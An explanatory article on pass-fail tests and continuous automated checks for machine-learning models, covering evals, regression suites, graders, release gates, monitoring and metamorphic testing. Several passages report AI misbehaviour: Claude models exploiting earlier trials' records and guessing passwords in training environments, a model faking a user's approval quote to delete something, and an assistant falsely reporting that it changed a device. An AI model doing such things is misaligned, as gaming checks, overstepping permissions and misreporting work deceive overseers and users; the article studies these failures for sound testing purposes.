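# Pass-fail tests and continuous automated checks for machine-learning models

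## What a pass-fail test of a model consists of

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The best-known examples are large language models, which read text and write replies. Companies build agents by giving these models tools, such as a customer database or a payment system. Developers often retrain the model, edit its instructions or swap in a newer version. After each change, someone has to decide whether the system is fit to use, and much of that decision is now based on automated tests.

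A pass-fail test is a fixed procedure that runs a model on chosen inputs, grades the outputs and returns a verdict of pass or fail. Engineers borrowed the idea from ordinary software. Practitioners often speak of "evals", short for evaluations, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) defines as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output. An eval may produce only a score, so a pass-fail test needs a few extra parts to reach a verdict.

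### The six parts

Suppose the managers of an online shop insist that its support chatbot never invent a refund policy. The written policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and leaves many situations unmentioned.

A pass-fail test starts from a *claim* it is meant to establish. "Never invents a refund policy" is too loose to grade, because it is unclear whether a chatbot breaks the rule by turning 30 days into "about a month" or by offering to ask a supervisor. A workable version is that every refund term the chatbot states appears in the written policy. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same initial specification and interpret the edge cases differently, so defining the claim often takes longer than people expect.

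The test also needs *inputs*. An input and the rule for which outputs are acceptable make up a test case, and a set of test cases that are run and counted together is a suite. The shop might write 200 customer questions. The policy answers some of them directly. It doesn't cover others, which are included because a model has the most room to make things up there. In a few, the customer insists that a colleague already promised 90 days. The suite also needs questions whose correct reply is a plain statement of the policy, because otherwise a chatbot that apologised and answered nothing would pass. Anthropic met a version of this problem while building web search tests for its Claude models. A suite that checks only whether the model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything.

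The *run conditions* are everything else that could change the result: the model's version, its instructions, the tools it can use, the number of attempts at each question, and anything left over from earlier attempts. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from previous trials. The shop is more likely to test its chatbot without the policy look-up that the live version has, which amounts to testing a different product.

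A *grader* then decides whether each output is acceptable. It can be a program, a person or another model. A program could extract every number of days and sum of money from a reply and compare them with the policy, but it would miss "we always make exceptions for regular customers". A second model, given the policy, could catch that sentence but would make some mistakes of its own. In Anthropic's sketch of a refund test for a support agent, a model judges whether the reply rests on the policy that the agent looked up, while programs check that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100.

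The *threshold* is the score at which the verdict changes from pass to fail. If the chatbot answers each of the 200 questions five times, there are 1,000 replies to grade, and the shop might require that none of them contain an invention. A chatbot that passes could still invent something in a later reply.

The last part is the *action* that follows from the verdict. Here a fail might block the new version until someone has repaired it. The test is then part of a gate, a point in development that a model or change may not go beyond without passing stated tests. It helps to decide on the action in advance, because a team that sees a failing score just before a launch has a strong incentive to conclude that its threshold was too strict.

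### What software engineers mean by these words

Bender's *Testing Overview*, an account of practice at Google, gives a minimal example. The test creates a calculator, has it subtract 5 from 2, and checks that the answer is −3. This is a unit test, which tests one small piece of a program, such as a single function. Broader tests check how several pieces work together or run the whole system from end to end. Google's rough guideline is 80% unit tests, 15% tests of interactions between components, and 5% tests of the entire system. The calculator test has all six parts, though most are trivial. Its grader, for example, only checks whether two numbers are equal.

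A regression is a behaviour that was acceptable in the previous version but not in the new one. Regression testing looks for such losses after a change. According to the industry glossary entry reproduced in imbus' *regression testing*, it looks for defects in *unchanged* areas of the software. Anthropic applies the term to agents and says that a regression suite should pass at nearly 100%, because it covers what the agent could already do, while a suite that measures new abilities should start with a low pass rate. Once the agent has mastered the newer tasks, they can move into the regression suite.

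Continuous integration means doing all this many times a day. In Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024), a programmer copies the shared code, makes a small change and writes tests for it, fetches colleagues' latest changes, runs all the tests again, and only then sends the change back. A server repeats the build and the tests on a separate machine. Everyone on the team goes through this process at least once a day. A single failing test stops the build.

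The practice seems to work. Bender recounts that in 2005, at one point, more than 80% of releases of Google's search server contained bugs that affected users and forced a rollback. The team's lead required tests with every change and ran them continuously, and within a year the number of emergency releases had halved. This is a before-and-after account of one team, with no comparison group, but the number of changes reached a record high over the same period, so a drop in development activity is unlikely to explain the improvement.

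Automated checks carry over from ordinary software to models fairly easily, but the meaning of a passing result carries over less easily. Anthropic, for example, offers developers a sample configuration that runs an agent's whole test suite every night and whenever someone proposes a change to the agent's instructions.

### How a model differs from a calculator

A model has no complete specification. Someone testing a calculator can work out independently that 2 minus 5 is −3, and so knows the right answer beforehand. Testers call such an independent source of right answers an oracle, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists a well-defined oracle among the assumptions of ordinary testing that machine learning violates. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gave the underlying reason: people need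 machine learning exactly when they cannot express the behaviour they want as software logic. For example, the shop probably wouldn't need a language model if it could list every acceptable reply about refunds.

How much this rules out is debatable. A rule that no refund may exceed $100 is as strict as anything in the calculator test, and Anthropic recommends program-checked rules of this kind wherever they fit. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), drawing on a taxonomy by Dobslaw and Feldt, therefore seems to overstate the problem when it treats strict assertions about the output of language-model applications as nearly impossible. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more useful distinction. Unit tests still work on the conventional code around a model, such as the part that parses a request. They don't work on free text, because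 one question has many valid answers and a comparison of "expected" with "actual" rejects most of them. For free text, the test suite serves as the missing specification, so correct behavior is undefined in any situation the suite leaves out.

A language model also usually picks each next word partly by chance, so it can pass a question on one run and fail the same question on the next.

Sculley and colleagues argued that engineers cannot count on a change to one part of a machine-learning system leaving the rest alone, and summed up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In an ordinary program, an engineer can trace which parts call which others, and can often say with confidence that an edit to the shipping page won't affect refunds. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, put the same questions to the old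 and new versions of five small open models, with the randomness switched off, and counted the questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. One version of the Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On a set of programming problems, the old versions had between 43 and 125 correct answers, depending on the pair, and each new version lost between 10 and 17 of them, or at least 8% in every pair. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so the rate may not carry over to those systems. The reason for comparing versions case by case still applies to them, because an average can rise while individual answers go wrong.

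The change being tested may be to the model's instructions rather than to the model itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company added a line to its coding agent's instructions in April 2026 to limit the length of the agent's messages. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regressions. After the release, a broader set of tests showed that the change had made the agent worse at programming, with a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after shipping it.

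Sometimes someone other than the testers changes the model. *Testing the Untestable* (2025) lists silent updates among the difficulties of testing software built on language models. In a silent update, a supplier alters the model, and the shop's chatbot behaves differently although nobody at the shop has edited anything. A pass therefore applies only to the version tested, under the conditions of the test.

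### Benchmarks, monitors and red teaming

Three other activities look enough like pass-fail tests that people use the words interchangeably.

A benchmark ranks models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives coding agents real problem reports from popular software projects and runs each project's own tests on the repairs. Each repair passes or fails, but the benchmark as a whole yields a percentage, which lets people compare one model with another or with last year's. A score of 80% is not in itself a pass or a fail. A company could turn the benchmark into a pass-fail test by refusing to release any coding model that scores below 75%, but it would then have to explain what a score of 75% is meant to show.

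A monitor checks a model in live use, so it covers what customers actually type, including questions that no test author thought of. Anthropic values it for that reason. However, problems reach users before the developer learns of them. A monitor also has no answer key. It can flag a reply that mentions 90 days, but somebody still has to determine whether the reply was wrong.

Red teaming is a search for failures in which people, or other models, try to make the system misbehave and change their approach as they learn what works. If asking the chatbot about refunds gets nowhere, a red-teamer might pose as the shop's manager or keep pressing it over forty messages. A repeatable test needs a fixed procedure, so it can't adapt in this way. But once a red-teamer has found a trick that makes the chatbot invent a policy, the shop can add it to the test suite and check every later version against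 it. A red-teaming exercise that finds nothing is harder to interpret than a pass, because the result depends so heavily on who was trying and for how long.

### The two errors

A test can be wrong by passing a model that lacks the property the test is meant to establish (a false pass) or by failing a model that has it (a false fail).

| | Test returns pass | Test returns fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the property | Correct pass: the release goes ahead | False fail: developers hunt for a fault that does not exist, and users wait for an improvement |
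| Model lacks the property | False pass: users, and anyone they deal with, meet the fault | Correct fail: developers repair the fault before release |

A false pass harms users first, and usually more than it harms developers. Anthropic's length limit was a false pass, and users of the coding agent got worse code for four days. Developers are affected later, through complaints and repairs. A false fail affects the developer immediately. When Anthropic first ran Opus 4.5 on the CORE-Bench benchmark, the model scored 42%. A researcher then found faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the faults repaired and a less restrictive set-up around the model, it scored 95%.

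This difference in timing gives developers a reason to prefer lenient tests, and strict tests can also fail a faultless model. Suppose the shop's grader wrongly flags one sound reply in 500, independently each time. If the test uses 1,000 replies and allows no flagged replies, a faultless chatbot would fail about 86% of the time. Tolerating a few flagged replies makes this less likely, but it also lets through a chatbot that does invent a policy now and then. Improving the grader is the only way to reduce both errors together, and it costs more.

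False fails can also lead to false passes. Bender reports that engineers at Google who encountered slow or erratic tests found ways around them, and that some skipped the tests entirely when submitting changes.

### Dijkstra's remark

The best-known statement about the limits of testing is in Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), which concludes that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Dijkstra reached this conclusion by considering a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can try only a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

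The remark has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has few enough possible inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying every one. Working programmers also accept less than proof. Fowler, in *Self Testing Code*, wants a suite good enough that a pass leaves the team confident that the code has no substantial defects, which is a sensible standard for most software.

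Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. That works for a program built from parts small enough to check. A trained model does not come in such parts, so its developers rely on sampling far more than he thought wise. Sampling works well for other engineers, such as a manufacturer that tests 1% of its hard drives to infer the defect rate of the whole batch. But course notes from MIT warn that this inference assumes a continuity or uniformity among defects that software lacks. It is not obvious whether models behave more like the hard drives or more like the multiplier, and later sections examine how far Dijkstra's remark holds for them.

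## Where automated checks run, from training data to live service

Developers who can only sample a model's behaviour have good reason to also check what produces it, and to keep checking after release. Automated checks run at six stages. The times below are rough because they depend on the system's size.

| Stage | What triggers the check | Point of comparison | Time it may take | What a fail stops |
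|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | New or altered data | A written description of valid data | Minutes to hours | Use of that data |
| Training code | Every change to the code | Known properties of working code | Seconds to minutes, longer for the full pipeline | The code change |
| Snapshots | A set point in training | Earlier snapshots and earlier models | Minutes to days | Sometimes the training run, more often nothing until someone investigates |
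| Release candidate | A proposal to release | Fixed thresholds and the current version | Hours to days | The release |
| Gradual release | A pass at the previous stage | The old version, running alongside | Days or weeks | The move to more users |
| Live service | The clock | Quality at launch | No end date | Nothing directly: an engineer gets an alert and may restore the old version |

### The ML Test Score

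*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), an influential early list of such checks from Google, sets out 28 tests for systems such as those that predict which advertisement a user will click. The tests fall into four groups of seven. The data group covers "features", the individual facts a model receives about each case, such as the user's country. The model group includes checking whether a simpler model would do as well. The infrastructure group covers the machinery that trains the model and puts it into service, and the monitoring group covers what happens after launch.

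A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and circulating the results, and a full point for having a system that runs it automatically and repeatedly. The team's final score is the lowest of the four group totals. A team with full marks in three groups and no monitoring therefore scores 0, which Breck and colleagues describe as "more of a research project than a productionized system". Averaging the totals would have given the same team 5.25 and put it in the top band, for "exceptional" testing. Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they considered all four groups important and wanted teams to attend to each. They acknowledged the drawback that an engineer can automate several tests without changing the score.

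Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found no test that more than 80% of them used. One team discovered that the thousand-line file that created all its features had no tests. Another realised that it had no way to notice if its worldwide service began giving poor predictions in just one country.

The score measures how much a team tests but not how well, so a test with a uselessly lenient threshold earns the same point as a good one. The data tests are also designed for features that engineers pick by hand. In 2017, teams that worked only with images or audio felt that many of these tests didn't apply to them, and much the same is true for a language model trained on raw text.

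### Data and practice environments

The basic data test uses a schema, a list of expectations that a program can check. Breck and colleagues give the examples that an adult is between one and ten feet tall and that "the" is probably the most common word in English text. They also recommend testing that when a user asks for data to be deleted, it is also removed from the training data and any model trained on it. These tests are best run early, because a bug that distorts a feature in both the training data and the test data may be almost impossible to find later. The model can score well on test data that is wrong in the same way as the data it learned from.

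Language models now also learn through reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives the model tasks in simulated environments, scores its attempts automatically, and adjusts it towards whatever scored well. A faulty environment therefore does the same kind of damage as faulty data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that some computer-use tasks opened on a login screen but supplied no password, and so rewarded the model for guessing common ones. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments, found that around half either encouraged such shortcuts or made them possible, and withdrew those from future training runs until it could improve them.

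Anthropic had tested new environments for such shortcuts before using them, but with older, less capable models, which missed some of the shortcuts. It also hadn't gone back to the older environments after improving its procedure. A pass meant only that one particular model had failed to find a shortcut. The finding also came too late for the model in training. In a later evaluation with login screens but no passwords, Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the login details every time, as did the other Claude models that Anthropic tested.

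### Training code

Training a model to completion takes too long to repeat for every code change, so engineers use shorter tests. Breck and colleagues found that generating random input and training for a single step exposes many common mistakes. Engineers can also check that the error falls over a few training steps, that the model can memorise a tiny dataset, and that an interrupted job resumes from its last saved copy. Breck and colleagues advise against "golden tests", which compare a partly trained model with a stored result from an earlier run, because a failure gives little clue to its cause and engineers tend to update the stored result without investigating.

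Quick tests can miss faults that only matter at scale. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained a small language model, mentions a subtle bug in the code that splits the model's layers across several processors. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), every processor started from the same random seed instead of its own. The team found the fault only after the model had processed a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and was doing worse than expected, and they had to restart the whole run. A one-step training test would probably have passed, because the model was learning, just not well enough. A check that the seeds differ would run in a fraction of a second, but someone would have to anticipate the fault to write it.

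### Snapshots and internal use

Anthropic evaluates several snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points during training. It bases its final judgement of the model's risk on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The trend is useful when a single score is close to a threshold, because a steady rise over several snapshots is harder to dismiss as chance.

Some checks run during training. At every training step, an older Claude model reads a sample of the new model's practice attempts and flags any in which the new model looked for answers outside the task's materials. On a large family of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of its attempts, compared with between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier Claude models. These figures include only the cheating that the older model detected.

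Slow evaluations have to begin before training ends. For example, the experts who tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help someone make biological weapons mostly worked with an earlier snapshot. Anthropic calls that snapshot representative, which seems reasonable, but the results apply to the final model only if later training changed nothing important.

A company's own staff usually get a new model well before the public does. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, highlights a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of its models as agents. A review held only before public release would have come too late for nearly all the severe incidents that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, because they involved earlier internal versions.

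However, a one-day review is unlikely to find rare behaviour. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user.

### The release candidate

Breck and colleagues recommend that an automated system approve or veto every newly trained model before it reaches users. They recommend comparing the model with both a fixed threshold, such as an error below 5% on each important slice of the data, and the previous release, for example by allowing the error on a slice to grow by no more than one percentage point. The fixed threshold is needed because a model whose error grew by 0.9 points per release would pass the comparison with the previous release ten times running and end up nine points worse. Comparing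 releases also catches sudden increases that stay below the threshold, such as a jump from 1% to 4%.

For agents, Anthropic's January 2026 guidance pairs the regression suite with a capability suite, which measures new abilities. A falling score in the regression suite suggests that something has broken. Developers use failures in the capability suite to decide what to work on, so a low score there needn't block anything.

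Combining routine and difficult questions in one score can hide a loss. Suppose the chatbot in the online shop example correctly answers all 100 routine refund questions in its suite and 30 of the 100 difficult ones. A new version gets ten of the routine questions wrong but answers 20 more of the difficult ones correctly. The overall score rises from 65% to 70%, although customers with routine questions are now worse off. Descript, a company whose agent edits videos, runs separate suites for quality and for regressions.

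Capability suites also become less useful as agents improve. Qodo, a code-review start-up, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's one-attempt coding tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo had to build a new set of tests to detect those gains.

Anthropic suggests a first suite of 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that a small suite can detect. Detecting smaller effects takes a larger suite. If a change to a coding agent's instructions lowers the pass rate, Anthropic recommends in its training material that someone review the change before it is adopted.

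### Blocking checks and tracked checks

A blocking check stops the change or release when it fails, while a tracked check records a number for people to look at. Anthropic's sample test for a support agent includes both. The test fails if the agent doesn't process the refund or takes more than ten turns. It also logs the number of turns, the amount of text and the response time, so the number of turns is used in both kinds of check.

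Tracking suits measures for which nobody can yet defend a threshold. Blocking suits behaviour that no other merit can make up for, and an overall score handles such behaviour badly. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, describes a release system that combines several measures into a weighted average:

*R* = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*m*<sub>i</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>

Here each *m* is a measure between 0 and 1, such as the share of replies that comply with policy, and each *w* is its weight. In the version that puts most weight on response times, policy compliance has a weight of 0.15 out of 1, so a fall from perfect compliance to zero would by itself lower the score by only 0.15. Maiorano therefore also makes policy compliance a blocking check, which a high overall score cannot override.

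The formula leaves out any measure that a run fails to produce. In Maiorano's experiments, a measure of answer relevance came back empty every time and dropped out of the average. The system lists missing measures beside the score, which is adequate for tracking, but a blocking check would be safer if it counted a missing result as a fail.

### An experiment with planted faults

Maiorano also planted faults to test whether the blocking checks work. The system under test used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to send support tickets to the right department under rules such as never asking for a password. One altered set of instructions removed key safety rules, and another skewed the choice of department. Maiorano ran the original and both altered versions on 60 tickets from each of two collections, one from general customer support and one from an IT help desk.

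| Planted fault | Tickets | Policy compliance before | Policy compliance after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules removed | Customer support | 96.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Safety rules removed | IT | 93.3% | 0% | Fail |
| Skewed choice of department | Customer support | 96.7% | 88.3% | Fail |
| Skewed choice of department | IT | 93.3% | 91.5% | Fail |

All four altered versions failed, but almost any check would detect a fall in compliance from above 90% to zero. The result shows that the check was connected properly and can block a release, but it is little evidence that the check would catch a fault that affects one reply in fifty.

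The smallest drop, 1.8 percentage points, amounts to about one ticket in 60. Maiorano had also run one unchanged set of instructions three times on samples of 200 IT tickets, and compliance ranged from 94% to 96.5%. A drop of 1.8 points could therefore easily be chance, and statistics are needed to tell whether it is. The system did reject the version with that drop, but Maiorano reports no harmless alteration for comparison, so a check that rejected every change would have produced the same four verdicts.

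Another of Maiorano's results suggests how a moderate fault might go undetected. An ordinary revision of the instructions, which the paper discusses mainly for its effects on speed and accuracy, lowered average policy compliance by about eight points on both collections. That drop is as large as the one the skewed instructions caused on customer support tickets, where they failed the check. A more informative experiment would introduce progressively smaller faults, along with some harmless changes, to find the point at which the check can no longer distinguish faults from harmless changes.

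### Gradual release and the live service

In a gradual release, or canary release, the new version first handles a small share of real traffic while the old version handles the rest. If nothing goes wrong, engineers raise the share. Breck and colleagues recommend this partly because past data may not resemble what users send today, and partly because a new model may not work with the system that serves it. For example, a model trained with newer code can depend on an operation that older servers lack, so those servers cannot load it. Breck and colleagues also advise engineers to practise restoring the old version before an emergency.

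The drawback is that faults surface long after the decisions that caused them. Rare faults also take longer to appear when the new version gets only a small share of traffic. If the shop has 1,000 chats a day and sends 1% of them to the new chatbot, a fault that affects one chat in 200 will appear about once every 20 days. Anthropic estimates that comparing the two versions on users' actual outcomes takes days or weeks, and the comparison needs enough traffic.

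After launch, engineers check whether incoming data still fits the schema and whether the quality of predictions has declined. They can also check that each feature is computed identically in training and in live use, since a system often uses a different program for each. Breck and colleagues described this check as perhaps the most important and the least used. When the values differ, the model receives inputs unlike those it learned from. These errors caused problems for a wide range of Google teams, but few tested for them, partly because the test is hard to build.

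Quality is easier to measure for some systems than for others. An advertising system records almost at once whether the user clicked, but the shop has no comparable record of whether its chatbot answered correctly.

Tests that run only when the developers change something also miss a supplier's unannounced model updates and, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* points out, changes to the documents the model consults. Repeating the release tests on the live service at scheduled intervals can catch both. A failure may be hard to act on, because the shop can restore its own old instructions but not a model that its supplier has withdrawn.

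### Turning an incident into a permanent test

Anthropic recommends that the team responsible write a test case for every incident in live use and keep it in the suite as a regression test. This can be difficult for an agent, because the failure may have depended on a series of model replies and database look-ups that will not repeat exactly.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records the input and output each time an agent calls a model, uses a tool or chooses between routes. Developers can later replay the run, taking some steps from the recording and running others live with new code. In one example, a user asks for a trade worth about $1,000, but the agent mistakes the sum for a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The developers then add a limit to the trading tool. To test the fix, they replay the model's original mistaken request from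 the recording, run the repaired tool live, and check that it blocks the sale.

Chawla and Koul tried this on six recorded failures, including a refund whose amount came from the order number and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the test failed the original code and passed both the repaired code and a harmless edit. A comparison test that replayed every step, including the tool's, failed all three versions every time because the repaired tool never ran.

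They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as altering a comparison or a constant. The tests flagged 51. Another 110 did not change the outcome on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The remaining 31 altered details that the tests are designed to ignore, such as a status label. None of the changes the tests missed would have let the recorded failure happen again, but some might matter for a different request, because each recording covers only one request.

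Chawla and Koul simulated the model calls in these experiments with a stand-in that always gave the same reply. They replayed the suite 20 times with identical results, which shows that the replay mechanism works but not how well it would work with a real model whose replies vary. They also wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, and they present the six successes as a check of the mechanism, not as a detection rate.

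The six tests take under four milliseconds in total and make no model calls, so a team can run them on every code change. They are fast because they replay the model's recorded replies from the day of the incident. If the team switches to a new model, the tests still use the old model's replies, so their results don't change. They can confirm that the limit on the trading tool still works, but the team has to run the new model to find out whether it would request the same mistaken trade.

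## What a single test case asserts and how it is graded

When a team runs a new model instead of replaying old replies, a grader has to judge new outputs. Most inputs have no recorded correct output. Testers call this the oracle problem, which *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines as a situation where verifying the result of a test case is extremely difficult or impossible.

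*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains why paying people to write the expected answers is rarely enough. A language model's failures can be rare and depend on small differences in phrasing, so finding them may take millions of inputs. Teams also tend to build on a model that somebody else trained, so they lack the labelled examples that earlier developers collected for training and could reuse for testing. And when a question has several acceptable answers, the people labelling it may disagree.

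Test authors therefore replace "the right answer" with a narrower rule that a program can check. The table applies five such rules to the online shop's chatbot. For each rule, the last column gives an output that would pass even though the shop wouldn't want it.

| Type of assertion | Input | Rule | Bad output that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | "How many days do I have to return a jacket? Reply with a number." | The reply is 30 | "30", from a chatbot that says 60 when asked for a full sentence |
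| Executable check | A request for a formula that computes the refund due | The formula gives the right sum for ten sample orders | A formula that is wrong for other orders |
| Required or forbidden content | "Can I return this after 60 days?" | The reply contains "30 days" and not "exception" | "30 days is only a guideline" |
| Final state | "Please refund my order" | The database shows one refund of the right amount and no other change | A correct refund with a misleading explanation |
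| Relation between outputs | One question in two wordings | Both replies give the same terms | The same invented policy twice |

Even a test with an exact answer needs a rule for responses that are slightly off. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) accepts any number within 0.1% of the reference answer. Under that rule, the CORE-Bench grader would have accepted Opus 4.5's answer of "96.12".

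Rules about content are easy to program, but they check only what they specify. IFEval, a widely used benchmark, consists of 541 prompts with requirements that code can verify, such as a minimum of 400 words for a blog post about sleep. Repeating the word "sleep" 400 times would meet that requirement. Passing one such case is also weaker evidence of passing similar cases than one might expect. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expanded each IFEval prompt into a set of ten similar prompts, for example by rewording it or changing the word limit. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts. When it had to satisfy all ten versions to pass a case, its score was 18.3% lower in relative terms, or about 78%. If GPT-5 had failed 4.1% of all the prompts independently at random, it would have passed only about 66% of the sets,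 so its failures probably cluster around certain requests.

Checking the final state matters most for agents, because an agent's account of its own work can be false. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes an assistant that said it had changed the state of a device when it hadn't. A test that checked only the reply would have passed it. The same assistant sometimes changed devices that the user hadn't mentioned, so the rule has to check both that the requested change happened and that nothing else changed.

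### Relations between outputs

The last row of the table is an example of metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998. The tester specifies how the outputs for related inputs should compare, without knowing what any of the outputs should be. Terragni's example is a program that squares numbers. Whatever it returns for 7, it should return the same for −7. In general, a metamorphic relation has the form

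*R*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) ⇒ *R*<sub>o</sub>(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>))

where *f* is the program, *R*<sub>i</sub> is a relation between the inputs (here, one is the negative of the other) and *R*<sub>o</sub> is the relation that should then hold between the outputs (here, they are equal). A computer can generate as many pairs as the tester likes, and the one relation grades them all. The drawback is that a program that returned 7 for both 7 and −7 would pass too.

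Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how much this drawback matters. They ran about 560,000 tests, based on 36 relations, on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. In one test, GPT-4 answered that two statements had no clear relation, but when the researchers paraphrased the input, it answered that one followed from the other. The test could flag the pair because at least one answer had to be wrong, but it could not establish which.

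The models violated the relations in 18% of the tests. Because the inputs came from datasets with known answers, the researchers could also count the errors the relations missed. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, usually because the model made a similar mistake on both inputs. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. The relations therefore flagged only about a quarter of the wrong original answers. In a further 11% of all tests, the relation failed although the original answer was right, probably in many cases because the model got the altered input wrong.

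Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the input more, or less, than the tester intended. One program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a model could reasonably misread. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the software behind the study, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

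Checking the altered inputs first removes some of these errors. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) generated about 127,000 negated test questions and used a model to compare each with its original. The model rejected 16.9% because the change went beyond simple negation. Most of the rejected questions used the word "never", which adds a reference to time.

Terragni recommends running metamorphic tests whenever the model or its instructions change and checking whether the failure rate changes. This is a good use for them because a false alarm caused by a garbled input will often occur both before and after the change, so it affects the comparison less. A rule that blocks a release after a single violation would be harder to defend.

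### CheckList

The best-known attempt to bring these ideas to language models is CheckList, a method and software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, developed when most commercial language systems did one narrow job. One such job is sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. CheckList asks testers to draw up a grid. The rows are abilities the job requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

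- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple inputs with known answers, much like a unit test. Testers can generate hundreds from a template such as "I didn't love the food", with slots for the negation, the verb and the noun.
- An *invariance test* alters the input in a way that shouldn't matter and requires the same prediction. Replacing one city with another shouldn't change the sentiment of a tweet.
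- A *directional test* alters the input in a way that should matter and specifies the direction. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues adapted invariance and directional expectation tests from metamorphic testing, so both work on unlabelled tweets. They allowed some tolerance. For example, a model failed an invariance test only if its prediction changed and the prediction's probability moved by more than 0.1. They then tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling at the time.

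| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is positive or neutral | Minimum functionality | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| A different place name leaves the prediction unchanged | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| An added insult doesn't raise the score | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

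Each percentage is the failure rate on many sentences of one kind. These rates don't estimate how often the services made mistakes for customers, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose to present tests with high failure rates and because few real tweets follow these templates. They do show that an average can hide a missing skill. BERT, a research model the team also tested, correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences containing negation in a standard benchmark of film reviews, but it failed 84.8% of the sentences in the table's second row.

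The commercial services passed simple fairness tests, such as treating "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues described the services as "just not unfair enough to fail these simple tests" rather than as fair.

Two trials examined whether CheckList helps people find faults. In the first, the Microsoft team behind the sentiment service spent about five hours using it. Customers had used the service for years, and the team already had benchmarks for negation and emojis. The team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many faults it hadn't known about.

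In the second trial, 18 people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. A third of them got no guidance, a third got a list of abilities to consider, and a third got the list and the templates.

| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
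| Faults rated worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list seems to account for most of the additional faults found. Adding templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but the number of faults found rose by less than one per person, a difference that could be chance with six people in each group. Participants rated the severity of the faults they found, but separate ratings by another person gave nearly identical results. For someone writing a first suite, deciding what to test probably matters more than generating many examples.

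### Similar tests on newer models

Language models have improved greatly since 2020 and are now unlikely to fail on a sentence such as "The food is not poor." *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 with a broader set of alterations to the input, across six tasks. The models still had weaknesses, especially with negation. Natural changes, such as a different sentence structure or a casual style, caused more problems than scrambled letters. On some tasks, the models trained to reason at length were less stable than the others.

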